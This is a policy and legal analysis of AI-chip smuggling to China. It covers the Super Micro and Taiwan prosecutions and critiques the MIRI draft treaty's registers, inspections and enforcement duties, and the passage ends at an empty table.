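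Governments are nonetheless acting on the findings. In late October 2026, eleven countries and the European Union issued a statement that highlighted the team's work and welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korea's cyber activities and overseas workers, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). Largely the same governments supplied the evidence and are imposing the penalties, so the two roles are much less separate than they were at the UN.

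Other UN panels have survived and still accuse governments by name, though Clément (2025), in *United Nations expert panels*, describes the panels as under considerable stress. According to Global Sanctions' *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report* (2026), the Libya panel found in its latest report that five countries without a veto had breached the arms embargo: Belarus, Egypt, Italy, Pakistan and Turkey.

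## What do known chip smuggling cases show about government involvement?

No international body is responsible for investigating smuggled AI chips, so the public record comes mostly from prosecutors and reporters. Prosecutors have to prove what a seller or broker knew and did, but they usually don't have to prove who used the chips, and they can't reach the users in China. Their cases therefore include much more about the people who sent the servers than about those who received them. Even if Chinese officials had secretly ordered half of the shipments, most of the indictments probably wouldn't show it.

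### The $2.5 billion server case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server builder Super Micro: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang got a Southeast Asian firm, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro shipped many of them through Taiwan. Company-1 then had a logistics firm repack the servers in unmarked boxes and send them to China.

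The group allegedly set up thousands of nonworking replica servers in warehouses to satisfy auditors. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. An inspector who copied one of those numbers could have matched it to a real sale and buyer, and would have concluded the server was still in Southeast Asia when it was already in China.

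Prosecutors accuse the three of conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of technology, but that figure is the amount Company-1 bought in 2024 and 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice says at least $510 million worth reached China between late April and mid-May 2025. It describes the total that reached China as massive but gives no figure for it.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and that Chang had not appeared in court by then. Super Micro, which is not a defendant, has cut ties with all three men and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

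The case is good evidence that the sellers acted for private profit. Prosecutors say that the defendants wanted to increase sales, and Company-1 was at one point Super Micro's 11th most profitable customer. But we can infer almost nothing about the buyers from the sellers' motive, because a broker would want the same margin from an army as from a cloud company.

The Justice Department named no customer in China and did not allege that any official took part, though it may well know more than it has published. The defendants, Company-1's executives and the brokers used encrypted messages to discuss, among other things, where in China to ship the servers. Those addresses would do more to identify the final users than anything in the public charges. An army research institute's address would point to a state buyer, though the question would remain open if the servers went to a freight warehouse.

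Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) cites unnamed people who identified Company-1 as the Bangkok firm OBON and the Chinese technology company Alibaba as one of several end customers. US authorities have not publicly accused either company. Alibaba said it had no business relationship with Super Micro, OBON or any of the brokers, and had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centers. Bloomberg could not reach OBON for comment.

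Even if these sources are right, they describe a large company buying computing capacity that it had commercial reasons to want. Under the attribution rules discussed earlier, the purchase would be China's act only if officials had instructed Alibaba to make it, or had directed or controlled it. Bloomberg does not report any allegation that they did.

### Taiwan's 130 servers

The Taiwanese case is smaller, but the published account is more detailed. According to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026), a company called Flying Tiger Technology got onto Nvidia's list of approved buyers and ordered 130 Super Micro servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. The company said the servers would go into a data center run by Chief Telecom, which had neither the electricity nor the bandwidth for them. Prosecutors say that a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office knew this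 and still told Nvidia that the required checks were complete.

Seventy-four of the servers reached Chinese buyers. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that 50 went through Indonesia, 16 went directly to China, and eight went through Japan and then Hong Kong. The authorities seized the remaining 56. Nvidia said it would work with Taiwan to resolve the allegations, and Super Micro said its cooperation had led to the arrest of two of its former employees.

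Flying Tiger's head, who is still at large, allegedly received more than $21.2 million from the 74 servers, or about $286,000 per server. That money is enough to explain the scheme without government involvement.

The sellers also seem to have improvised. Their original buyer could not pay, so the chief executive of a Super Micro distributor referred them to a Chinese buyer. For the next batch, they got another buyer through someone who had heard about the servers from a Super Micro sales manager. A state procurement network would probably have had its money and customer ready before anyone placed an order. This is some evidence against the idea that officials directed the export scheme, though a government laboratory could still have been the final buyer.

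Prosecutors in the other American cases mostly describe the same methods. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) lists companies that looked legitimate, transit points in Southeast Asia and relabeled goods. In one case, three people allegedly tried to buy chips worth millions of dollars from a California hardware company and ship them through Thailand, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports that another owner of a California technology company is accused of helping smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers.

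Two of the four people in the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* are Chinese citizens, and all four live in the United States. Citizenship alone does not link those two to China's government.

### How many chips?

Prosecutors give figures in dollars, so the chip counts here are rough estimates. If a server with eight chips costs between $300,000 and $500,000, then $2.5 billion buys roughly 5,000 to 8,300 servers, or 40,000 to 67,000 chips. The 74 servers from Taiwan would hold about 600 chips.

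Even official descriptions of a single case do not agree. In the Justice Department's announcement, an FBI official refers to "hundreds of servers", but at the same assumed prices, the $510 million of servers that went to China in the spring of 2025 alone would number 1,000 to 1,700.

Estimates for the whole trade are much less certain. CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide because prosecutions give only a minimum, and the total could be twice what the authorities have found or 20 times as much, depending on the share they catch. Resale listings can lead to overestimates, since several dealers may advertise the same server. The 2024 figure also excludes the largest known shipments of Blackwell chips, which came later, so it is a poor guide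 to the current rate.

Despite this uncertainty, some networks are evidently large enough to matter for frontier AI. Even if each chip counts as only one H100-equivalent, Company-1 alone would have bought about a fifth to a third of the 200,000 needed for a training run of 10^27 operations. But the chips allegedly went to several customers, and nobody has published evidence that they ended up in one cluster.

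The scale of the trade suggests that Beijing probably knew about it, at least in a general sense. American newspapers have written about chip smuggling for years, and it would be strange if Chinese officials had not read about it. But general awareness of the trade does not show that they knew about a particular shipment.

### What is known about the users

Procurement records are the best public evidence of state buyers. In January 2024, Reuters reported that, according to tender documents, dozens of Chinese military bodies, state research institutes and universities had bought restricted Nvidia chips. An army unit in Wuxi, for example, had sought three A100s in October 2023 and one H100 the following January. Reuters also used tenders in its April 2024 review, mentioned earlier, of chips bought through local resellers. Nvidia said it complies with US export rules and requires its customers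 to do the same.

An army's purchases are acts of the state, and its procurement records are fairly trustworthy because the buyers wrote them at the time for their own purposes. But a tender may not prove that the buyer received anything, and it rarely shows when a chip entered the country.

The quantities were also tiny. Three chips are useful for research but far too few to train a large model. A small order placed openly with a local dealer is not evidence that the army organized smuggling abroad. Buying these chips is not illegal in China, and the army published the tender, which suggests that it saw nothing to hide.

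There is less public evidence about what officials knew. Bloomberg reports that the Chinese parent company of an official Nvidia partner disclosed to Beijing that it had procured Super Micro servers containing banned chips. If so, someone in the Chinese government received written notice of at least one purchase. Bloomberg does not say which office received it or whether anyone responded. The disclosure may have been a routine filing that no one with authority over imports read. Still, it is better evidence of official knowledge than anything in the American or Taiwanese charges, because the buyer itself reported a specific purchase.

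Doing nothing after such a disclosure would amount to tolerance, but China has not always been permissive. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that Chinese customs had stepped up inspections of Nvidia chips at major ports, apparently to push Chinese companies toward domestic chips rather than to support American export controls. The inspections make it harder to argue that Beijing was steadily directing companies to smuggle in as many Nvidia chips as they could.

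In the most prominent allegation about a particular user, a senior US official said in February 2026 that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, which were probably in its data center in Inner Mongolia. According to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), the official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment, and Nvidia declined to comment. The Chinese embassy in Washington said that Beijing opposes the "expansive use of export controls" and the politicizing of trade and technology, which neither confirms nor denies the claim.

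US law generally allows Chinese companies to rent chips in foreign data centers, so training a model on Blackwells need not involve smuggling. The case for diversion therefore depends on where the chips were, the part of the allegation that the official called only "likely".

The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of its use of American chips. It might do that. But after that prediction, both finding the signs and failing to find them seem to support the accusation, so an investigator would need evidence other than the model, such as delivery records or photographs of the racks. An unnamed official's claim about a rival country, with no disclosed basis, would carry little weight under the International Court of Justice's approach to evidence in its genocide case.

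Even if the claim is true, DeepSeek would be a private user of smuggled chips. Forkast reports that the company raised about $7.4 billion in June 2026, in a round that involved discussions with a state-backed semiconductor fund, and describes this as a sign that private enterprise and state objectives are aligned. They may be, but companies everywhere take government money and share government goals. The discussions also took place months after the alleged training run, so they cannot show who paid for the chips.

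Local officials presumably approved the data center's land and electricity, so an investigator could infer that they knew about a large data center. But the officials would have had no obvious reason to know which company's chips were inside.

### What the exporting and transit governments did

The same questions apply to the governments of the countries the servers passed through on their way to China, starting with the United States. Super Micro audited its sales to Company-1 and paused shipments in October 2024. It paused them again in April 2025 but quickly lifted the hold. According to the charges, the $510 million worth of servers went to China in the weeks that followed. The Commerce Department did not ask for shipments to stop until August.

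Counting all ten months against the government would be unfair, because a state does not automatically know what a company suspects. The better evidence is that US officials had considered controls on chip shipments to Thailand three times, including one draft rule meant specifically to address smuggling, and had adopted none of them. If the United States had been under a treaty duty to prevent diversion, an accuser could have shown that its officials knew of the risk and had a suitable measure ready. The UN panel on Libya reasoned in much the same way about states that did not inspect suspicious ships.

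The US government could reasonably reply that due diligence does not require every measure its officials have drafted, and that license requirements also burden honest buyers. But its enforcement was thin. CNAS found in 2025 that a single American export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. A wealthy state whose companies were selling billions of dollars' worth of these chips in the region would find it hard to argue that this amounted to using the means reasonably available to it.

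The United States has since done more, including the prosecutions. EconoTimes reported on 1 December 2026 that the Commerce Department would require licenses for advanced chips going to five countries, with an exception for firms headquartered in the United States. That exception may matter because, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), a CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. The record shows weak prevention followed by stricter enforcement, and none of it suggests that the US government wanted the chips to reach China.

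Thailand's position is harder to assess. OBON created Siam AI, which promotes itself as the country's national AI cloud. Siam AI's chief executive, a nephew of former prime minister Thaksin Shinawatra, used to run OBON. He told Bloomberg that he left OBON when he started Siam AI and that Siam AI was not involved in any smuggling. A Thai government spokesperson declined to comment. The Next Web (2026) reports that Thailand's digital ministry previously said it expected partner companies to comply with export controls.

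These connections are a reason to ask questions but weak evidence of state involvement. Calling its product sovereign does not make a company a state organ, and being related to a former prime minister does not make someone an official.

Import records are more useful. If OBON is Company-1, it ordered $2.5 billion worth of servers in two years, but the only data center it is publicly known to have planned was a small one in Bangkok. Trade data also show that its server imports rose steeply in April and May 2025. A customs analyst who compared the imports with the planned data center would have had good reason to ask where the servers were going. Nobody has shown that any Thai official made this comparison, and without a duty to monitor such imports, it may not have been any official's job.

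A US Commerce Department officer also inspected a warehouse that Company-1 had rented, though the conspirators allegedly fooled the officer with replicas. Such an inspection normally requires at least the host government's consent, so the local authorities do not seem to have been shielding the warehouse from outsiders.

Malaysia went further in July 2025, when it began requiring a permit for the export, transshipment and transit of high-performance AI chips of American origin. Several months later, Gigabyte shipped its servers to the Malaysian customer in the trace described earlier. If those servers did later leave Malaysia for Shanghai, an investigator could ask whether anyone applied for a permit. An application with a false destination would suggest that the smugglers deceived officials. If officials issued a permit that openly named a buyer in Shanghai, Malaysia would have approved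 the transfer. If nobody applied, the smugglers evaded the rule, but one evasion does not show that Malaysia enforces it badly.

Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 for allegedly misleading suppliers about who would use the servers, some of which had gone on to Malaysia. The government has said it is not obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls but expects companies in Singapore to take account of them. The charges are fairly strong evidence against official tolerance of smuggling, because Singapore had no international duty to pursue the men.

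The same is true of Taiwan, which seized 56 servers and charged nine people. But Domino Theory's *Taiwan Chip Smuggling Indictments Raise Questions About Corporate Compliance and Legal Loopholes* explains that exporting advanced chips to China is not a crime in Taiwan, so prosecutors relied mainly on charges of forgery and breach of trust. If the sellers had told Nvidia and Super Micro the truth and the companies had approved the sales anyway, prosecutors might have had no case, even though the same servers would have reached the same buyers.

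Under an agreement that required parties to prohibit diversion, Taiwan's police work would count in its favor, but the missing law could by itself be a breach. Europe would have a similar problem, since its export list does not cover this trade either, according to The Next Web's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026).

### Why breaking US law does not put China in breach

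Suppose an investigator could prove the worst of these suspicions, that a ministry in Beijing ordered 5,000 smuggled servers for the army, paid a broker to get them out of Thailand and told customs to let them in. All of this would be conduct of the Chinese state.

China would still probably not have committed an internationally wrongful act, because it never promised the United States or anyone else that it would keep these chips out. The United States has extended its export rules to many goods that foreign companies make with American technology, but those rules bind the companies and not their governments, because one state cannot create an obligation for another by passing a statute.

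The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international arrangement on exports of dual-use technology, does not change this. It is not a treaty, and its few dozen member states coordinate their lists of controlled goods but apply the controls through their own laws. China is not a member.

An American lawyer might invoke the territorial duty from *Corfu Channel*, but would have to name an American right that China had violated. The United States has a right to decide what leaves its territory, but no general right to have other governments enforce that decision after the goods have left. Most states would object strongly to such a right because it would let any large exporter set trade rules for other countries.

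China could have breached some other obligation. For example, if its officials had secretly carried out enforcement or intelligence operations in Thailand to get the servers out, Thailand might have a complaint about its sovereignty, regardless of what the cargo was.

American rules have also changed too often to serve as a stable standard. The United States began requiring licenses for Nvidia's weaker H20 chips in April 2025 and allowed some sales to resume later that year. In December 2025 President Trump decided to let Chinese firms buy H200s, one of the chips in the Super Micro indictment, but by February disagreements over the conditions had held up the shipments. A promise that a Chinese company makes to obtain an American license does not bind its government.

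This limits what the existing cases can establish. They can show that a person broke American or Taiwanese law, and sometimes that a state organ ended up with the chips. The parent company's disclosure to Beijing illustrates the remaining gap. No agreement obliged governments to investigate reports of banned chips, so the officials who received the disclosure could lawfully ignore it. Under such an agreement, it would have put China on notice and started a period in which China had to act.

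## What duties would an AI agreement have to place on governments?

No treaty yet requires governments to act on reports of smuggled AI chips, so the duties described here have to be drawn from proposals. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) provide a detailed draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, and believe that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could cause human extinction. Their draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a thousandth the size of the 10^27 run discussed earlier.

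The text is useful even to people who think that ban excessive, because any limit on computing capacity needs rules for undeclared chips. Its authors call the draft illustrative and its numbers guesses. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the drafters admit that they are "not well-versed in international law". Unsurprisingly, a close reading turns up gaps, most of which would be easy to fix.

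### What the draft requires

The main duties apply to a "covered chip cluster", a set of AI chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations, the level at which the draft requires monitoring, and two years to reach the prohibited 10^24.

Chips in the same place count as one cluster, so a pallet of boxed servers in a warehouse seems to qualify even if nobody has plugged them in. One modern server may be enough, because the eight B300 chips in each of the servers smuggled out of Taiwan have well over the 1,280 gigabytes of memory in 16 H100s. The draft would therefore cover many transit warehouses as well as data centers.

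Under Article V, each party "ensures" that all covered clusters in its jurisdiction are in facilities it has declared to the Coalition Technical Body, the draft's monitoring body. Within 120 days it must submit a register of the clusters' locations, the types and numbers of chips, and their serial numbers where available, and it must update the register at least every 90 days. It must give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, and the transfer cannot go ahead until the technical body approves it. Broken chips count as working ones until the technical body certifies their destruction, which stops smugglers from writing off working chips as scrap.

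Smaller sets of chips may stay where they are, and a party only has to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and detect anyone who combines the chips into a cluster. Under Article IV, a party also may not permit anyone in its jurisdiction to carry out a prohibited training run.

These differences in wording change what an investigator has to prove:

| Duty | What the investigator would have to prove |
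|---|---|
| "Ensures" that clusters are in declared facilities, read as a guarantee | A covered cluster was in the country and outside any declared facility |
| The same duty, read as a promise of best efforts | The same facts, and a reasonable measure that the government failed to take |
| Keep the register accurate | The entry was false or missing on the date it was due |
| Make "reasonable efforts" to monitor smaller holdings | A reasonable measure that the government failed to take |
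| Not permit prohibited training | The run took place, and the government knew or should have known and let it continue |
| Not sell or transfer chips without authorization (Article VI) | The sale was the state's own act |

Suppose inspectors find 40 undeclared H100s in a rented building. If Article V is a guarantee, they can count the chips, check the register and report a breach the same day. Under Article VI, no party "sells or transfers" chips without authorization. Read literally, this covers only sales by the state, so to find a breach of Article VI, inspectors would first have to attribute the smuggler's sale to the government.

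### Does "ensures" mean a guarantee?

The accused government would cite the seabed opinion, in which the judges treated a duty to "ensure" as a promise to do one's utmost. It could also point out that Article V gives parties 120 days to find and declare every covered cluster, while in the draft's own appendix Scher and colleagues expect the smallest ones, with 16 to 100 H100-equivalents, to take until the second year. It would be odd for governments to guarantee a result by day 120 that the drafters expected to take much longer.

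I think most lawyers would agree that the accuser has the better textual argument, because the next paragraph of Article V uses "reasonable efforts" for smaller holdings, and drafters usually use different wording to mean different things. The commentary also lists the existence of undeclared clusters among the violations that whistleblowers could report. The obligation is therefore more likely to be a guarantee, but a government could dispute that for years. One extra sentence would settle the matter by stating that a party is in breach if an undeclared covered cluster is on its territory, whoever put it there.

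The register may be more useful than the guarantee. In the invented trace, the records stop for more than six months, and no government has to explain the gap. If the reseller's stock had been large enough to count as a cluster, the transit state would have had to update its register at least twice in that time, recording whether the servers were still in the warehouse. Nobody would have to attribute a false entry to the government, because it would be the government's own statement, as an end-user certificate is. But the entry could be an honest mistake based on the reseller's lies.

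### What the draft leaves out

The draft has no rule on attribution. If a ministry paid a broker who smuggled chips, an investigator would have to rely on the general law, including the demanding test of effective control.

The draft also sets no standard of proof for finding that a party has violated the agreement. It lets the technical body's political overseers order an inspection on "credible information", and lets a party take military action on "credible evidence", but defines neither phrase. The two phrases sound almost the same, although a mistaken inspection wastes a few days and a mistaken airstrike may kill people.

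Under its one presumption, anyone who develops AI without authorization and above the training limits "shall be assumed" to be trying to create superintelligence. Investigators therefore don't have to prove what the developer wanted, but the presumption does not help them find out whether a government was behind the project.

For smuggling, a more important omission is that no article expressly requires parties to make it a crime to smuggle or hide chips, although Article IX requires penalties for prohibited AI research. A party could leave its prosecutors as poorly equipped as Taiwan's were.

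Other proposals also give smuggling little attention. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and their verification. Seven include a registry of chip locations, and six include challenge inspections (short-notice inspections of suspected sites). Only two, including the MIRI draft, have a measure for detecting illegal chip trade. The comparison covers technical feasibility but not legal questions.

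One of the eight comes from *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025). According to IAPS, a think tank that contributed to the paper, it analyzes several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, it includes the registry and the challenge inspections but no measure against illegal trade.

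### From a question to an airstrike

Under the MIRI draft, a state that suspects another party of hiding smuggled servers first tells that party about its suspicion. The other party has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain. Scher and colleagues chose five days instead of the ten that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows because digital developments spread quickly.

A government can send a register entry and a customs record within five days, but it can hardly find out in that time who rented an office in another country under a false name. The draft also has no provision for a missed deadline. It would be better to list the documents due within five days, allow about a month for the investigation, and make a missed deadline a breach in itself.

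If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the accuser can go to the Executive Council, which can call a challenge inspection. The accused government must then open the site within 24 hours. Meanwhile, other parties may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it, which should make it hard to drive the servers away. A country can face at most 20 such inspections a year. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors, so a government could stall by rejecting names. To limit this, the technical body would keep lists of approved inspectors.

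The larger obstacle is the Council. Its only initial members are the United States and China, and an inspection needs consensus, so either government can block an inspection of a suspected site on its own territory. Thailand would have no vote on inspecting a site in Thailand. The draft requires consensus for all "proactive" Council decisions, which presumably include a finding that someone broke the agreement, and it does not exclude the accused member from the vote. Each member can also veto the technical body's decisions.

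Scher and colleagues say that they modeled their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention's voting rule is nearly the opposite of theirs. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the members of a much larger council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused votes. A state that requests an inspection therefore does not need its rival's permission, although no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

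The paper defends the Council's design on the grounds that it should reflect the power of the two countries that any AI agreement would need in order to work. That is reasonable, and a treaty that lets one of them convict the other might never get signed. Excluding the accused member would not work either, because the Council has only two members and the accuser would be left as the sole judge. A better solution is to give the technical body an express power to publish findings of fact that no member can veto, and to leave the consequences to the Council.

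If the Council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, make the offender give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions". These include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, states are supposed to try measures such as sanctions first, but MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes military operations as an option if other methods fail.

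A party may take a Protective Action without the Council's prior approval if it has credible evidence that "a State or other actor" is trying to develop superintelligence in violation of the agreement. Other parties promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews the action afterward, but if the United States or China carried it out, that country could presumably block a finding that the action was excessive.

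A Council member could therefore veto an inspection of its own data center but not an attack on it. An inspection does little harm to an innocent government and may clear it, so it should face fewer obstacles than an attack.

Scher and colleagues would reply that superintelligence could kill everyone, so states cannot wait for certainty. If they are right about the danger, the harm from a missed violation is enormous, and a fairly low probability of guilt could justify drastic action. But the danger is an equally good reason to make inspections easy. The legal basis is also shaky, because the draft relies on the right of self-defense in the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and many governments would deny that a training run is one.

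A Protective Action also does not depend on attribution. If a criminal group hid a large cluster in a country whose government had done its best to prevent this, another party could still bomb the building. The draft requires the action to be necessary and proportionate, but it does not require the attacker to first ask the host government to shut the cluster down.

### A duty to take measures

Governments could instead promise only to take reasonable measures against smuggling, as they have done for other dangerous goods. Three existing texts show that it matters a great deal how precisely the agreement describes those measures.

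The Chemical Weapons Convention is the most precise about domestic law. Article VII requires each party to pass criminal laws that prohibit people and companies on its territory, and its nationals abroad, from doing what the convention forbids states to do. A party may not permit forbidden activity in any place under its control, and it must set up a national authority to deal with the OPCW and other parties. Inspectors can check most of this by reading the party's laws. A similar clause in a chip agreement would expose a gap like Taiwan's before anyone smuggled a server, and would cover a national who works as a broker in a neighboring country.

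UN Security Council resolution 1540, from 2004, requires all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from private groups. It calls for "appropriate effective" laws, border controls, and controls on exports, transshipment and end users. Chip smugglers exploit weaknesses in these same controls, so the list is a useful starting point for an AI agreement. But governments can easily disagree about what is "appropriate", and the committee that oversees the resolution does not investigate alleged violations.

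The Arms Trade Treaty, adopted in 2013, requires every party involved in a transfer of weapons to take measures to prevent their diversion. Under the same article, Article 11, the exporting state must assess the risk beforehand, and a party that detects a diversion must take appropriate measures, which may include warning other states and investigating. These duties cover the whole route, whereas Article V of the MIRI draft mostly binds whichever state the chips are in. But the treaty leaves the choice of measures largely to each government, so an accuser would struggle to prove a breach unless the government had done almost nothing.

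A clause like that would leave a monitoring body in the position of the Yemen panel, which never named a measure that Iran had failed to take. An agreement can avoid this by listing the required measures. It could require parties to license resellers, inspect every warehouse above a certain size twice a year, and suspend any reseller that cannot account for its stock. Investigators could then compare a government's records with the list.

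However, a government could do everything on the list while its intelligence service bought smuggled chips through a front company. Scher and colleagues worry that a country might deliberately undermine its own search for hidden chips. Scher and Thiergart assume that the main threat comes from well-resourced states, and these are the states best able to produce convincing paperwork.

### A presumption that the state can rebut

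An agreement could set a duty between a guarantee and a promise of best efforts by presuming that a state failed in its duty if inspectors find an undeclared cluster on its territory, and letting the state show otherwise. The state might produce the permit that the building's owner obtained with false documents, the report of its last inspection, and the arrest warrants it issued after the discovery. *Corfu Channel* shows that general international law does not shift the burden of proof in this way, but parties can agree to a special rule that does.

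A government that has inspected its data centers can easily prove it, but an outsider may find it almost impossible to prove that a government has not inspected them.

The presumption should be only that the government failed to prevent the violation. Investigators should still have to prove that the government took part, since an undeclared cluster is weak evidence of who ordered the chips.

A facility's size should also affect whether a government is presumed to have known about it. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The presumption is fair for a facility above 10 megawatts, since somebody had to approve its power supply, but it would often be wrong for 20 chips in an office basement.

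*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests using reporting duties to decide who is to blame. A host government can reasonably be expected to notice a violation on its territory sooner than an international body. If it reports a company, that could indicate that the company is complicit, and if it reports nothing, the government itself could be complicit.

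A duty to report violations works best for large ones, which involve thousands of chips running for months. Even then, a government may fail to report a violation innocently, because its officials didn't look for it. The agreement could therefore treat failure to report as a separate breach, but as only one piece of evidence that the government was complicit. The breach would be easy to prove if the government had received a warning.

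Baker and colleagues also note that an agreement could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate with verification, or define the refusal itself as a procedural violation. The procedural rule is safer because an innocent government may refuse to protect military secrets. That excuse should weaken if verification improves. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI governance credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets.

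A presumption favors governments that keep good records. A poor but honest state may have inspected a warehouse and lost the report, while a dishonest state with more money can fabricate reports. The monitoring body would therefore have to check a sample of the records against the warehouses themselves.

### Making it safe to confess

Suppose customs officers find 60 undeclared H100s in a warehouse 200 days after the agreement takes effect. If the government has guaranteed that there are none, reporting them means admitting a breach. A minister worried about that might prefer to split the chips into four lots of 15 and store them separately, so that each lot falls below the threshold. The MIRI draft prohibits this, but the prohibition can be enforced only if someone discovers the split.

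The draft requires parties to report and halt any prohibited training run they discover, but gives them nothing in return. An agreement could instead exempt a party from sanctions over a hidden cluster if it reports the cluster within, say, 14 days of finding it, secures the chips, supplies their serial numbers and opens an investigation. The breach would still go on record, so a country that reported a new cluster every month would have to explain why.

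A guilty government might wait until inspectors are about to arrive and then report itself. Under the MIRI draft, this would be especially easy for the United States and China, because the technical body must give both of them all the information it receives. The protection should therefore apply only if the government's report arrives before anyone else's. It should also exclude chips that a state organ bought. Otherwise, a ministry could smuggle chips for years and escape sanctions by reporting them just before inspectors arrived.

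Chips smuggled before the agreement pose a related problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had already taken 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China. China would have 120 days to register those in covered clusters, with serial numbers, and the technical body would pass the register to the United States. American prosecutors could then trace thousands of illegal sales back to the brokers. Owners who depended on those brokers would therefore have a strong reason to hide their chips, and the Chinese government might not want to press them to register. An amnesty for chips declared on time, with a ban on using the register to prosecute earlier sales, would probably get more of them registered, but it would also let some smugglers go free.

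### The case against strict duties

A guarantee is most attractive when governments can find what they have promised to find, but many can't find small clusters. Scher and colleagues think locating 10,000 chips is likely to be relatively easy, locating 1,000 is uncertain, and locating fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detecting hidden chips is the first problem an AI agreement has to solve that becomes intractable as the relevant clusters shrink.

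Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified facilities housing only 15 percent of the total. Its search targeted large sites, and governments have powers that a research group lacks. Still, a state with a dozen trained inspectors would have little chance of finding every basement that holds 17 H100 chips.

If such a state gave a guarantee, it might be in breach nearly all the time, as might most of its neighbors. Other governments would then learn very little from a finding of non-compliance, and the monitoring body would have used up its credibility on clusters that would need almost two years to reach the prohibited level of training.

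A guarantee also makes it cheap to frame another country. A rival's intelligence service could spend about $500,000 on chips, have a shell company install them in a rented office, and tip off the inspectors. Unless the agreement made an exception, the framed country would be in breach even if it proved who had done it. Under a rebuttable presumption, it could use that proof to clear itself.

Weak states might respond by staying out of the agreement. The MIRI draft discourages this by creating a presumption against selling chips to non-parties, so a poor country would have to choose between joining an agreement it could not obey and going without new AI chips. If it stayed out, it could become a haven. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that customers whom a cloud provider turns away can move to one in a less regulated jurisdiction.

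None of this justifies excusing rich states with large data centers. They have the staff to meet a guarantee, and a guarantee is useful against them because an accuser has little chance of finding out what happens inside their governments. An agreement could impose the guarantee only on clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents, use the presumption for smaller ones, and lower the threshold as detection improves. Every party, however poor, could still owe the cheaper duties, such as keeping a register and answering questions on time. The states that gain most from the agreement could pay for the training and equipment that others need, and resolution 1540 already invites states to offer this kind of help.

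Much of the objection to strict duties is to the harsh consequences of breaching them. Baker and colleagues describe a series of steps for ambiguous findings that starts with a request for clarification and a focused investigation, then moves to more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of the suspect's AI clusters, and partial penalties. A monitoring body could use a similar series when it has found a clear breach but is unsure of the government's role. If the first consequence of an undeclared cluster were only that inspectors sealed the chips and the host state had 30 days to explain them, a careful government would have much less to fear from a guarantee.

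## Which findings would point to a government rather than a criminal network?

No court or treaty has a settled test for telling a government's chip smuggling from a criminal network's. The test proposed below combines the law of state responsibility with the practice of the UN panels and the weapons inspectors. It assumes an agreement in which each party promises to keep an accurate register of AI chips, guarantees that no large undeclared cluster is on its territory, takes specified measures against diversion, and neither acquires undeclared chips nor helps others acquire them.

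### Four findings

A monitoring body would do better to choose among four findings, each about one state and one duty. If it can only choose between "responsible" and "not responsible", it will often have to claim too much or say nothing. The details in the model sentences come from an invented case, which is worked through at the end of this section.

| Finding | Minimum evidence | Model sentence |
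|---|---|---|
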